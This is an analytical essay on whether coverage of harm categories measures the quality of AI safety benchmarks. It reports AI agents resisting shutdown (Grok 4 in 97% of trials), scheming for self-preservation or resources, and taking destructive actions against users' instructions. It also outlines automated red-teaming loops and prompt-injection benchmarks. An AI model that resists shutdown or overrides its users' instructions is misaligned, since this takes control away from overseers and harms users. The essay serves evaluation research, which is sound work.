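Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, did this for five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. They created thousands of faulty versions of each program by making small changes, such as reversing a condition. From the developers' tests, they randomly drew 31,000 test suites of fixed sizes, ranging from 3 to 3,000 tests. For each suite, they measured code coverage in three ways and counted how many faulty versions it detected.

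Coverage always predicted effectiveness less well among suites of the same size than among suites of all sizes, because larger suites have higher coverage and also find more faults. When suites of all sizes were compared together, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of faults detected was between 0.79 and 0.95 for every program, where 1 would mean that a suite with higher coverage always found more. When only suites of the same size were compared, the correlation for the program Apache POI fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size. For Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to practically zero.

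Inozemtseva and Holmes also measured a test suite's depth, meaning the share of faults it detected in the code it ran. Among suites of the same size, depth generally correlated only weakly with coverage. Stricter kinds of code coverage predicted effectiveness no better than the simplest kind. They concluded that programmers should use coverage to find neglected parts of a program, but not as a target.

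Gopinath and colleagues disagreed in another 2014 study, which compared 250 Java projects and found that code coverage correlated strongly with the share of planted faults that tests detected. Taking the number of tests into account did not improve their predictions. Their question was different, though, because they compared programs, while the other study compared test suites for the same program.

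Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, later tried to resolve the contradiction. They argue that fixing the number of tests is misleading for two main reasons. First, developers write tests to try out a new feature or reproduce a bug, not to reach a set number at random, so the number depends on what they need to test. Second, coverage and the number of tests are so closely related in practice that holding one fixed is bound to weaken the other's correlation with fault detection, which makes it meaningless to ask which of them is responsible for finding the faults.

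A third objection applies to studies that record only whether a test suite found a particular fault. If 90% of the suites find it, the ordinary correlation coefficient cannot exceed about 0.58 under standard assumptions, however closely coverage and fault detection are related. This is a serious problem for some later studies but a smaller one for Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of many faults that each suite found and used a rank correlation.

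The first objection is weaker for safety benchmarks than for software. MLCommons decided in advance on 1,000 prompts per hazard, and every benchmark maker with a limited budget has to choose between more categories and more prompts in each. It is therefore useful for them to ask, as Inozemtseva and Holmes did, whether test sets with higher coverage find more than others of the same size. Researchers could answer this by drawing many equally large test sets from a big pool of prompts with known results, then checking whether the sets that cover more categories reveal more distinct weaknesses.

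The analogy with code has limits. A test cannot find a fault in a line of code that it never runs, but no one can identify the part of a language model that handles fraud. A prompt about fraud could reveal a weakness that also affects answers about weapons and self-harm, so a benchmark might find a failure mode without covering every category where it occurs. But a prompt about fraud tries only one of countless ways to ask about it, whereas a test that runs a line of code does exercise that exact line. Full harm coverage is therefore probably weaker evidence of thorough testing than full code coverage, which is already weak evidence.

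### What a full cell and an empty cell can show

An empty cell is more informative than a full one. Whatever the failure rate in an empty cell, the benchmark has no chance of detecting it with prompts from that cell. Putting one prompt there can make a large difference if the failure rate is high:

| Failure rate in the cell | Chance of a failure with 1 prompt | With 5 prompts | With 100 prompts |
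|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% |

Testing every cell with a few prompts is an easy way to find gross failures, such as a chatbot that readily helps with an entire subject nobody had thought to test. That is reason enough to check for empty cells, as the audit of attack benchmarks did when it found that none of its three benchmarks tested attacks that disrupt a service. But once every cell has a few prompts, the coverage figure can be the same for a test that would probably detect a 5% failure rate and one that almost certainly would not.

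The value of a filled cell also depends on the purpose of testing. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes testing to find and remove faults from testing to assess how reliable a program is. Strange and difficult inputs are welcome for the first purpose, but for the second, inputs should occur as often in the test as they do in use. A method that is good at finding faults can still do little for reliability if users would rarely encounter those faults.

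AILuminate provides practice prompts for developers and grades for buyers. Its even split across twelve hazards suits developers, because it covers subjects that seldom come up in ordinary conversations. But the split makes the overall grade hard to translate into reliability, because a customer's users will not divide their requests equally among the hazards. Frankl and colleagues measured a fault's importance only by how often it causes failures, so rare but disastrous failures need separate treatment.

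Fixing the faults a test finds can also reduce the test's value. Hamlet and Taylor point out that once programmers have corrected the faults a set of classes was designed to expose, there is no reason to think those tests are still significant. Frankl and colleagues describe a correction as removing a "failure region", a set of inputs that all stop failing after the same change. When a developer trains a chatbot on a failed prompt, the region could be as small as that prompt and its close rewordings or as large as a whole style of attack, and repeating the prompt cannot show which. Even AILuminate's secret official prompts are only a partial check, because MLCommons drew them from the same pool as the practice prompts.

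Feffer and colleagues warn that red-teaming may miss harms that its instructions leave out. It may also miss failures within the harms it includes. Hamlet and Taylor give an example in which a program passes one test in each of 100 classes of inputs. Even on the generous assumption that this is as good as random testing, the result gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses. Hamlet and Taylor say that anyone defending a way of dividing inputs must show that its classes are connected to likely failures. For a harm taxonomy, that would mean collecting failures from real use and checking whether its categories would have led testers to them.

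## What does coverage show when automated systems fill the categories?

Language models can quickly write test prompts for thousands of categories, so a benchmark maker who uses one can reach 100% coverage of almost any list. That figure mainly shows that the model that wrote the prompts followed its instructions. Testers need separate evidence that the prompts match their categories, differ from one another and expose failures.

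### Writing prompts from the top down

In the simplest method, a program gives a language model the leaves of the taxonomy and asks for prompts about each. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built an early version called HARM, described in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*. They chose eight broad risks, such as crime, privacy and misinformation. For one of the eight, bias, they used a published list of demographic terms. For the other seven, they had GPT-4 draft lists in the same style, which they refined over several rounds. The taxonomy has 2,255 leaves in 274 groups.

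A program then picked a few leaves at a time and put them into a template with one of six ways of asking, such as role-play or a moral dilemma. GPT-3.5 wrote new questions from the template, using earlier questions as examples. Where possible, the first examples came from attacks written by Anthropic's crowdworkers. The program favoured leaves that had few questions and stopped at 128,766 questions, an average of 57 per leaf.

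If a generator spreads *B* prompts evenly over *K* leaves, coverage is 100% for any minimum up to *B* ÷ *K* prompts per leaf. Reaching full coverage at a higher minimum only requires generating more prompts.

To show the value of a fine-grained list of categories, Zhang and colleagues sorted the 148 self-harm prompts in BeaverTails into HARM's leaves, by keyword and by hand. The makers of BeaverTails had collected their prompts first and labelled them afterwards. Most of the 148 fell under a few leaves, such as suicide, and almost none concerned emotional harm. HARM has about 10,000 self-harm questions, spread evenly over all its leaves.

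Applying an outside list to BeaverTails was useful because it revealed a concentration that the dataset's own broad category had hidden. HARM's even spread is uninformative, because its prompts were generated from that same list. The comparison also puts the smaller dataset at a disadvantage, since HARM's self-harm branch has roughly 90 leaves and 148 prompts are too few to put even two in each.

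Some of those leaves have doubtful value. "Self-poisoning" and "self-induced poisoning" are separate leaves, as are "self-loathing" and "extreme self-loathing". "Chronic indecision" has its own leaf, as suicide does. It may well be better to concentrate a dataset's questions on suicide than to divide them equally between suicide and indecision.

Filling the same categories with different prompts can also greatly change the result. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system that generates prompts from AIR-Bench's 314 lowest-level categories and combines them with known attack methods. In a comparison across 43 level-3 categories, its prompts succeeded against a small Llama 3 model 90% of the time, while AIR-Bench's own prompts succeeded 21% of the time. One would expect a higher rate from a system built to attack, but the two test sets would have the same coverage figure.

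### Searching for the best prompt in each cell

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, and kept one prompt in each of the 100 cells. Their system improves the prompts by repeating five steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the grid and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt, first for the new cell's risk category and then for its style.
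3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Send it to the chatbot under test.
5. Have a judge compare the response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced, and keep whichever prompt led to the more unsafe response.

The search moves between cells because an attack that works for one kind of crime often works for another after small changes. When the researchers confined it to improving each cell separately, it did worse.

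A filled cell in Rainbow Teaming contains the most effective attack found so far, whereas one in HARM contains questions that may or may not cause a failure. Rainbow Teaming's grid therefore provides evidence about the chatbot as well as the test. After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92 of the 100 prompts successful against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98 against two others, so these models had weaknesses in nearly every combination of risk and style.

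A set of prompts can cover every category and still miss attacks that work. In a follow-up experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against the Llama 2 model, trained the model on the prompts from 12 of the runs, and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The attack success rate on those 300 fell from 92% before the training to 0.3% after it. When they ran the search again from the start against the retrained model, the success rate reached 39%. A benchmark made from the old prompts would have covered all 100 cells and made the retrained model look almost perfectly safe.

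Other researchers have since made coverage part of training. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained several attacking models and rewarded them for producing the requested combination of risk and style. They report a 27.63% improvement in coverage over earlier training methods. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that coverage has also become an explicit objective for attacks on AI agents. Such gains are evidence of better attackers, since earlier ones tended to repeat whatever worked, but they don't show whether the categories were the right ones.

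### HaloGuard's list of 2,940 subcategories

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a classifier that screens users' requests, with training data generated from a much larger list. The list has 46 written policies, 29 on harmful subjects and 17 on harmless ones such as education and daily life, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Requests within a subcategory also vary in framing, level of detail and answer format. One subcategory about arson has three options for each, which makes 27 combinations. The program that generates the data can count the examples in every combination and add more where there are too few.

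The developers argue that the fineness of the taxonomy limits how complete coverage can be, because broad instructions produce repetitive prompts. This is a good argument for an upper limit, but a finer taxonomy can still leave out whole subjects. Splitting arson into ten parts makes it possible to reach unusual requests about arson, but it doesn't add any subject that the list lacks.

They handle subcategories with few examples by setting a target number for each and by upsampling, which usually means repeating existing examples. Repetition can help a classifier learn a rare category, but in a test set it would raise the subcategory's count without raising its effective sample size.

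The best evidence for HaloGuard comes from prompts that other people wrote. On seven public benchmarks, the smaller of its two models had an average F1 score of 90.9, while the best competing classifier scored 87.0. The test was not fully independent, because the developers had used the training portions of some of these benchmarks as style examples. HaloGuard's largest leads were on two of the benchmarks used this way, ToxicChat and WildGuard.

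Results in other languages were much worse, although the 1.23 million training examples covered 46 languages. The smaller model wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in a group of South Asian languages that includes Hindi and Bengali. The developers attribute this to having little safety data in those languages. All of them would still count as covered in a simple tally.

### CART's search for weak areas

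*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that uses the results so far to decide what to test next. Its grid crosses 12 risk categories, such as hallucination and loss of human oversight, with nine capabilities, such as reasoning and tool use. The 108 cells are partly meant to reveal combinations that nobody has tested. One model writes the tests, a second is tested, and a third judges the responses.

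CART tests each risk category once, then chooses mostly by a method called Thompson sampling. For a category *r* with *n* tests and *f* failures, it draws a random failure rate from a beta distribution:

θ*ᵣ* ~ Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1)

It then tests the category with the highest draw. After a single test without a failure, 90% of a category's draws fall between about 3% and 78%, so it still has a fair chance of being selected. After 40 tests with four failures, 90% fall between about 5% and 21%, so the system will usually select a weaker area instead.

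This rule chooses among the 12 risk categories, not among the 108 cells. Testers can see from the grid that a combination is empty, but the rule does not use that information to choose the next test. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 found no failures, and 58 of the remaining 87 went to two risk categories. That left 39 tests for the 90 cells in the other ten categories. Even if those 39 tests had all filled different cells and the two favored categories had been filled completely, the run would have covered only 57 of the 108 cells, or 53%.

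The 282 tests in a longer run were also spread unevenly across a list of 17 risk categories. Hallucination had 75 tests, while two categories had four each.

| Minimum tests per risk category | Categories covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 of 17 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| 30 | 2 of 17 | 12% |

This is a reasonable way to allocate tests when the goal is to find failures. For every model with a baseline, CART found more failures than replaying the original benchmark prompts did. It also tested a wider range of capabilities. In one set of experiments on seven models, it produced results for 62 of the 63 combinations of model and capability, compared with 26 for replay. But Zhang, Lv and colleagues do not report how many tests each combination had, and they caution that a risk score of zero does not prove a capability safe. They also stress that the failure rates describe what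 the search found, not how often failures occur in use.

### Does a generated prompt belong in its cell?

Samvelyan and colleagues chose each prompt's cell in advance, partly to avoid relying on a classifier that might sort prompts wrongly. The label therefore records what the model was told to write. One of their two final judges, Llama Guard, partly checked the risk category, since it counted an attack as successful only if the response violated the assigned category. It counted 95% of the prompts against Llama 2 as successful. They did not run a similar check on attack style, so a prompt in the role-play column might contain no role-play.

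HaloGuard's developers had a judge compare each record with the policy behind it and rewrite those that had drifted. The judge could not read encoded text, so the developers skipped batches that contained it. Translation also introduced errors. One model, asked to translate a prompt into Swahili, wrote a refusal in Swahili instead, and the refusal entered the data labelled as harmless. For Amharic, the judge rejected 29 of 30 translations of harmful prompts that other checks had found accurate. The developers then switched that check off for Amharic and some other African languages. This may have been sensible, but these languages have the least data, and their labels are now also the least certain.

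A benchmark maker could test the labels by removing them and asking people to sort a sample of prompts into the categories. The share sorted into the intended categories would be worth reporting alongside the coverage figure. That share would need careful interpretation when the list is very detailed, since even experts often disagree about the narrowest categories.

### Near copies

A generator can raise its success rate by reusing a prompt that has already worked. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter in step 3, the success rate rose from 92% to 99% and coverage stayed the same, but the search put nearly the same prompts in many cells. A standard compression program could shrink the resulting collection to about a sixth of its size, compared with a third when the filter was on.

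The filter compares a new prompt only with the one it came from, so it can miss a close match elsewhere in the grid. It also compares wording, and two prompts can express the same idea in different words. Wang and colleagues argue that measures based on words or sentence similarity may not capture real differences in strategy. They instead count different combinations of risk and style, but this cannot detect repetition inside a cell.

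CART's test-writing model must vary features such as the setting, language or role, and record what it changed. It receives short descriptions of only the 12 most recent tests and the five highest-risk ones, so it can repeat an older idea unnoticed. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports coverage of six threat categories and separately scores how far each discovery is from known examples and public benchmarks. Separate scores are useful because a system can score well on coverage by rewriting old attacks.

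### Shared blind spots

GPT-3.5 wrote HARM's questions and graded the answers. In Rainbow Teaming, the same Llama 2 model rewrote the prompts and judged them during the search, but GPT-4 and Llama Guard did the final scoring. These two scorers agreed with human reviewers about as often as the reviewers agreed with one another. In a separate cybersecurity experiment, automated scoring counted every generated prompt as a success against all four models, while human experts counted 80% to 94% as successes.

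The choice of model to write the tests can matter even more than the choice of judge. Zhang, Lv and colleagues tried all 49 pairings of seven models as test writer and judge on one target, Kimi K2.6. Kimi's average failure rate was 57.8% when GPT-5.5 wrote the tests and 12.7% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Differences between test writers accounted for 73.9% of the variation, and differences between judges for 5.6%. Each pairing was run only once, so some of this is chance. Still, someone who used only Gemini to write the tests would have covered every risk category and found Kimi much safer than someone who used only GPT-5.5.

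Six other models later reviewed the 282 verdicts from a run in which Kimi had played all three roles, and agreed with 98.9% of them. Zhang, Lv and colleagues warn that the reviewers could share assumptions because they are also language models, and that they saw the original verdict during the review. Agreement about the responses also cannot show whether the run missed a test that none of the models would have written.

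Gaps in a taxonomy can go unnoticed when developers also use it to settle disputes over labels. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their classifier disagreed with a benchmark's label, judged each by their own written policies, and concluded that the benchmark was wrong in 731. Correcting these labels lowered the smaller model's measured miss rate on harmful prompts from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some corrections are easy to accept, such as relabelling as safe a request for a joke about men. But the developers had also used these policies to generate the training data, so if the policies omitted a real harm, the review would have counted the benchmark's correct label as an error.

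### Do people use the saved effort to extend the list?

The best reply to these objections is that automated generation frees people for work that models do badly. HARM's generator wrote more than three times as many questions as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. People who no longer have to write prompts can read the failures and look for missing categories. Adding a category also takes little work, because the generator can fill it as soon as someone describes it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues accept that their taxonomy may not include every malicious intention and invite others to propose additions.

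There is little evidence so far that automated systems discover new harm categories. GPT-4 greatly lengthened HARM's list, but under headings that people had chosen, and HARM reports that GPT-4's strength was listing similar concepts within a topic. Rainbow Teaming used fixed categories and left automatic discovery of new ones to future work. CART's default list has 12 risk categories, and its longer run used 17, with additions such as memory poisoning. CART describes the list as configurable and does not attribute the five extra categories to its search.

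HaloGuard's taxonomy has 2,940 subcategories, but its developers still wrote extra examples by hand for failures that "the taxonomy traversal does not reach", including some that involved personas and fictional settings. They also run a weekly contest in which outsiders attack the classifier, and successful attacks become training data. Both practices improve the classifier, but the developers do not report adding a subcategory as a result of either.

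Part of the obstacle is that these grids have no place to record unexpected harms. When Llama Guard scored Rainbow Teaming's prompts, a response that was dangerous in a way outside its assigned category counted as a failed attack. Anthropic's reviewers at least had the tag "Other". An automated system could keep a similar row for unsafe responses that fit no category, and people could review it before each new version. The number of new categories they found there would be better evidence of how complete the list is than the share of cells the generator had filled.

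## Which harms can a list of content categories not represent?

A spare row for unexpected responses would help people find missing subjects, but it could hold only harms visible in a response. Content categories assume that a judge can read one response and tell whether it is harmful. MLCommons, for example, says on its AILuminate page that the benchmark covers only "hazards arising directly from the content of the machine response".

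The violation rate depends on the same assumption, because it counts verdicts on single exchanges. Some harms depend on how two responses compare, what a user has read over the past month, or what a program did before it replied. If every exchange looks acceptable on its own, the rate is zero, however serious the harm. Testers can fill a gap within a category, such as a missing language or style of request, by writing more prompts. Adding prompts or categories doesn't capture these other harms, because it only adds more verdicts on single exchanges.

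### What AILuminate leaves out

Ghosh and colleagues list a number of things that v1.0 doesn't test. Apart from expert attackers, the main ones are:

| Left out of AILuminate v1.0 | What testers would have to examine |
|---|---|
| Bias | Differences across many responses |
| Hazards that develop during a long dialogue | Whole conversations |
| Cumulative effects of repeated use | The same people over time |
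| Accuracy of medical advice | Medical facts |
| Environmental impact | Energy, water and other resources |

The accuracy of medical advice could have been a content category, since a doctor can spot a dangerous dose in a single response. AILuminate checks specialised advice only for a disclaimer, so a wrong dose with a disclaimer passes, as does a wrong polling time. Checking accuracy would take medical expertise and money, but the test's format could stay the same.

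The other four need a different kind of test. Ghosh and colleagues call environmental impact "untestable" (their quotation marks), but only in the sense that no prompt can reveal it. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) suggest using the energy a system needs to answer as an early indicator. Researchers can then study local effects, such as how much nearby water a data centre uses for cooling.

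### Bias across many responses

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 job references for men and 1,000 for women with the same qualifications. It calls 40% of the men and 25% of the women brilliant. No reference demeans anyone, so the violation rate is zero for both groups, but the women will probably get fewer interviews.

The harm is the 15-point difference, and only a large sample can show it. Someone who read a single reference would have no reason to suspect bias. With ten references for each group, the standard error of the difference is about 21 points, so nobody could distinguish the bias from chance. With 1,000 for each group, it is about 2 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

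A list can have many entries about discrimination and still miss this. AIR 2024 has 60 such entries, but AIR-Bench's prompts for them ask the chatbot to do something discriminatory, and its judge rewards refusal. A chatbot could refuse all of those requests and still write the same references.

MLCommons says it excluded bias because bias requires a longer context or repeated interactions, but the benchmark's own pilot study suggests that at least some bias can be measured without either, by comparing responses instead of judging them separately. Ghosh and colleagues describe pairs of prompts that differ only in the gender of the person they mention. One prompt in a pair fits a known stereotype, such as ballet being for girls, and the other reverses it. Software scores how positive the single response to each prompt is, and the difference between the two scores is the measure of bias.

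The pilot covers only stereotypes about women and men that researchers have documented in English-speaking parts of the United States. Ghosh and colleagues describe its design but report no results. Positive language is also a rough measure of fair treatment, because a chatbot could steer a boy away from ballet in warm language. A difference between the two responses in a pair would also be hard to fit into AILuminate's grades, because neither response is a violation by itself, so there is nothing to count among the 12,000.

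Tests of bias were already common before this pilot. Weidinger and colleagues found 83 evaluations of what they call representation harms, which include misrepresenting groups of people and producing toxic content. About 17% of these evaluations dealt with gender and occupation. The discrimination benchmarks among them often tested only gender or skin colour and neglected traits such as age, religion, disability and social class. Testers can measure bias by comparing responses, but they still have to choose which groups to compare.

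### What builds up over a long conversation

A lonely person talks to a chatbot every evening for six months. Each reply is kind and sensible, but the person gradually stops seeing friends. A judge who read all the replies might find nothing to flag.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that effects like this call for studies that follow people over time. They cite Sherry Turkle's hypothesis that the isolation caused by overusing technology may appear only after frequent use and between sessions. If that is right, even a complete transcript would not contain the harm. They also cite a 1980 experiment in which repetition made messages more persuasive, but only up to a point. They describe the messages as AI content, which can't be right for 1980. Neither source shows that chatbots cause dependence, but both are reasons to look for it by studying users, which benchmarks don't involve.

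A study of dependence would also need a comparison group, because lonely people may already use chatbots more. Finding that heavy users are lonelier would not show which came first, the loneliness or the heavy use.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 143 (68%) use isolated single exchanges rather than whole conversations. To show an alternative, they built a small test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In some scenarios the teenager states the problem directly, and in others it comes out in a role-play or over several messages. The test can catch a chatbot that misses a gradual disclosure, but it can't measure how months of such conversations affect a teenager.

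In their test, the automated judge gave exactly the same rating as an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. Most of the disagreements arose because the judge kept to the explicit wording and missed a meaning that the expert inferred.

The system's own behaviour can deteriorate too. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a May 2026 review, cites research in which refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% once the text a model was working from exceeded 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Also, when the record of an agent's work grows too long, software summarises it, and the summary can drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The review reports real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions against their users' explicit instructions. None of the 40 benchmarks it covers tests for this failure, although it can happen without an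 attacker and testers could reproduce it fairly easily.

A user can also split a harmful task into requests that are each harmless and combine the answers.

### When the harm is an action

If an AI agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person and then reports, "Done, I've sent it," the harm is in the email. The reply contains no private information, so it passes AILuminate's rules for privacy and for the other 11 hazards.

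*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* gives reasons why safe text is weak evidence of safe actions. A filter can stop a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but it can't recall an email or restore a deleted file. Errors can build up over a series of steps, and each action changes the files or accounts the agent works with next. Agents also read web pages and messages in which attackers can plant instructions.

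Results from agent benchmarks support this. In SafePro, which has 275 tasks from 51 occupations, most models acted unsafely about half the time or more, even though they could recognise what was unsafe. In OpenAgentSafety, harmless requests led to unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of the tasks where safety was at stake. A list that sorts test prompts by the harm they ask for has no category for harmless requests.

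The most direct evidence comes from AgentLeak, a benchmark of privacy in systems where several agents work together. Its 1,000 scenarios cover areas such as healthcare and finance, and it checks the messages between agents and their shared memory as well as the final output. Checking only the final output would have missed 41.7% of the privacy violations, even with a perfect content judge.

### Hidden dispositions

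Some researchers worry that a model could behave well in tests and pursue other aims once people rely on it. Content categories are of little help here, because the worry is about what the model would do in a different situation. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds of a hidden aim after the test = odds before × *P*(results if there is a hidden aim) ÷ *P*(results if there is none)

If a model with a hidden aim would give the same answers in the test as a model without one, the results don't change the odds that the tested model has a hidden aim. This is true whether testers find no harmful answers in 12 categories or in 3,000. To learn anything about hidden aims, testers need a situation in which the two models would probably behave differently.

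Six of the 40 benchmarks in the agent review try to create such situations, for example by giving an agent the chance to avoid being shut down. In one, which ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, Grok 4 (since superseded) resisted shutdown in 97% of its trials. Another tested whether agents would scheme to preserve themselves or gain resources, and removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%.

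That second result shows why these tests are much better at revealing a bad disposition than at ruling one out. A tester who left out the tool would have reported a rate of 3% and might have concluded that the model had no such tendency. Only three of the six benchmarks assess dispositions directly. With the other three, testers infer the risk from outcomes or repeated patterns of behaviour.

### Effects on society, and the three layers

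If a million job applicants use the same chatbot, employers may get a million similar cover letters, even if each one is good. Weidinger and colleagues cite the loss of variety in ideas and creative work as an example of an effect that appears only when many people use a system. Other effects may be too small to notice in one person. If talking to a chatbot changed the vote of one user in 1,000, a study of a few hundred people would probably not detect it, but with 100 million users it would change 100,000 votes.

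To make room for such harms, Weidinger and colleagues divide evaluation into three layers. They use misinformation as their example:

| Layer | What evaluators study | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system and its parts, including its outputs and training data | Does it state falsehoods? |
| Human interaction | People using the system for some purpose | Do users believe them? |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the natural environment | Do people lose trust in shared media? |

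A bad result in one layer doesn't guarantee a bad result in the next. Users may not believe a chatbot's false statements if the product labels them clearly, and a country with trusted fact-checkers may suffer less from them. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once.

Safety engineers in some industries used to examine each component for ways it could fail, then treat the combined results as an assessment of the whole system. Weidinger and colleagues argue that this approach doesn't work when people and software interact in complicated ways. A grid of content categories has the same weakness, even if testers fill every cell.

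Content categories belong to the capability layer, but so do tests in which testers compare responses for bias, watch an agent's actions or probe for hidden dispositions. Testers can assess these three harms by changing what they measure about the system, but they have to study people to assess dependence and effects on society.

By October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues had collected every evaluation they knew of and found that most belonged to the capability layer. Tests were especially scarce for some areas of risk, including threats to human autonomy and harm to the economy or environment. They caution that the number of evaluations can't show whether an area is well covered, although finding none is a clear warning that it isn't.

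The scarcity may be partly due to the list coming from a group at Google DeepMind and its reviewers, who would have known more about benchmarks than about research on elections or labour markets. Their framework has lasted better than their count, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) still sets out the same three layers. The third layer is hard to use mainly because most effects on society can be observed only after a model is released, whereas a developer can run a benchmark beforehand. Before release, researchers have to rely on forecasts and on the record of similar technologies.

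### How many benchmarks look for the unexpected?

Yu and colleagues measured a different kind of coverage by sorting their 210 benchmarks according to whether people are aware of the risk and whether they understand it. This scheme is known as the Rumsfeld matrix, after the American defence secretary who popularised the phrase "known unknowns".

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmarks | Share | Example |
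|---|---|---|---|
| Known risks, with preset triggers | 170 | 81% | Fixed questions about familiar stereotypes |
| Risks people expect but don't fully understand | 33 | 16% | Automated searches for new jailbreaks |
| Known phenomena that safety testing neglects | 5 | 2% | Self-driving systems in unfamiliar conditions |
| Unforeseen behaviour | 2 | 1% | Models interacting in changing environments |

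Only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) clearly document which risks they leave out. In a separate assessment, Yu and colleagues gave AIR 2024 partial credit on this point. AIR 2024 compares its coverage with that of earlier benchmarks but contains little about risks missing from the laws and company policies it is based on.

The figures need some caution because the way the team chose the benchmarks doesn't make the sample representative. The true share of benchmarks that test known risks could be higher or lower than 81%. The team searched major conferences and a preprint library for papers with words such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy" alongside "benchmark", then coded them in batches. New batches had stopped revealing new patterns after 160 benchmarks, and the team continued to 210 to make sure. This is a reasonable way to find out what kinds of practice exist.

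Two authors first coded ten benchmarks independently and discussed their differences. All five then divided the sample, and a second author checked each assignment. A checker who sees the first answer is more likely to accept it. The paper gives no rate of agreement, although its own checklist for benchmark makers includes reporting one.

Several of the assignments are questionable:

- InjecAgent and AgentDojo both plant instructions in content that agents read, but the team put InjecAgent under known risks and AgentDojo under poorly understood ones.
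- One of the five benchmarks on neglected phenomena is a 2017 paper about children's rights and data, which isn't a benchmark in any ordinary sense.
- One of the two on unforeseen behaviour is a set of evaluations written by language models, which the team's own table describes as fixed and single-turn.

The last case reveals a problem with the unforeseen category. Researchers can discover an unexpected behaviour while building a test set, but anyone who runs the finished set is testing for a known behaviour. A fixed benchmark therefore belongs in that category only as a record of the discovery.

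Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends, which seems fair, because the two smallest groups could easily halve or double if someone else did the coding. The count for the largest group, known risks, is much more reliable. Even if the team had wrongly put 40 benchmarks in that group, it would still account for 130 of the 210, or 62%.

The matrix also doesn't show how many benchmarks go beyond content categories. A test can use long conversations to look for a familiar risk, or single prompts to look for a new one. The more relevant figure is the 68% of benchmarks that use single exchanges.

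### Can a better list solve the problem?

A defender of harm taxonomies could accept all this and reply that benchmark makers can add categories for actions and dispositions, or add axes to the grid. Some have done so, with mixed success.

*ATBench* replaces the single list of harms with three axes, labeling each unsafe episode by where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong and what harm resulted. In one example, a hidden instruction leads an agent to skip a check and post an unverified summary to a chat channel. A content judge would assess only the summary. The three labels also record the hidden instruction and the skipped check, which a developer would need to fix.

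The axes have 8, 14 and 10 categories, which makes 1,120 possible combinations. Only 497 of the benchmark's 1,000 episodes are unsafe, so the unsafe episodes can cover at most about 44% of the combinations. The more important change is that the judge has to assess whole episodes, which average about nine turns. In some episodes, an early step looks harmless and becomes dangerous several turns later.

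Judge models have difficulty telling whether an agent acted safely. *ATBench* tests this by giving them finished episodes to classify as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained on a list of content hazards, caught only 3.8% of the unsafe episodes. GPT-5.4 caught 87%, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. It chose the right label for the source of the risk in 34% of the unsafe episodes, for the harm in 30%, and for what the agent had done wrong in 14%.

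Some of those errors may come from mistakes in the labels, since people also found the last axis the hardest. Software generated the episodes, and five reviewers checked them all. They corrected at least one of the three labels in 129 of the unsafe episodes, about a quarter. Still, label errors can't explain a result as poor as Llama Guard's. A developer who used a content judge to monitor agents would miss nearly everything of this kind.

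*ATBench* includes societal harm among its ten kinds of harm, but the label records only what would plausibly follow from a simulated episode, not a measured effect on a society. Listing a harm as a category does not necessarily make it observable.

#### Forty benchmarks for agents

The agent review shows how far the field has moved beyond text. It sorts 40 benchmarks into ten kinds of risk, most of which a content list would lack:

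| Risk | Benchmarks that mainly test it |
|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 |
| Memory and stored information | 7 |
| Autonomy and human control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Planted instructions | 5 |
| Misuse of tools | 5 |
| Harmful tasks that users request | 4 |
| Pursuing a goal in unacceptable ways | 4 |
| Physical and other surroundings | 3 |
| Robustness | 0 |

Some benchmarks count under two risks. Coverage is 90% if a risk needs at least one benchmark to count as covered, and 60% if it needs at least five. Robustness here includes whether an agent behaves consistently when testers reword a task without changing its meaning. Seven benchmarks touch on it, but none was designed mainly to test it.

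*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* warns that such counts overstate the depth of testing. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 use sandboxes, which are isolated imitations of real systems, and 26 give agents only a fixed set of tools. An agent may look safe in these tests because it lacks the means to do damage. The first author assigned the risks alone, with language models flagging possible mistakes, and the review says this does not replace a second human coder.

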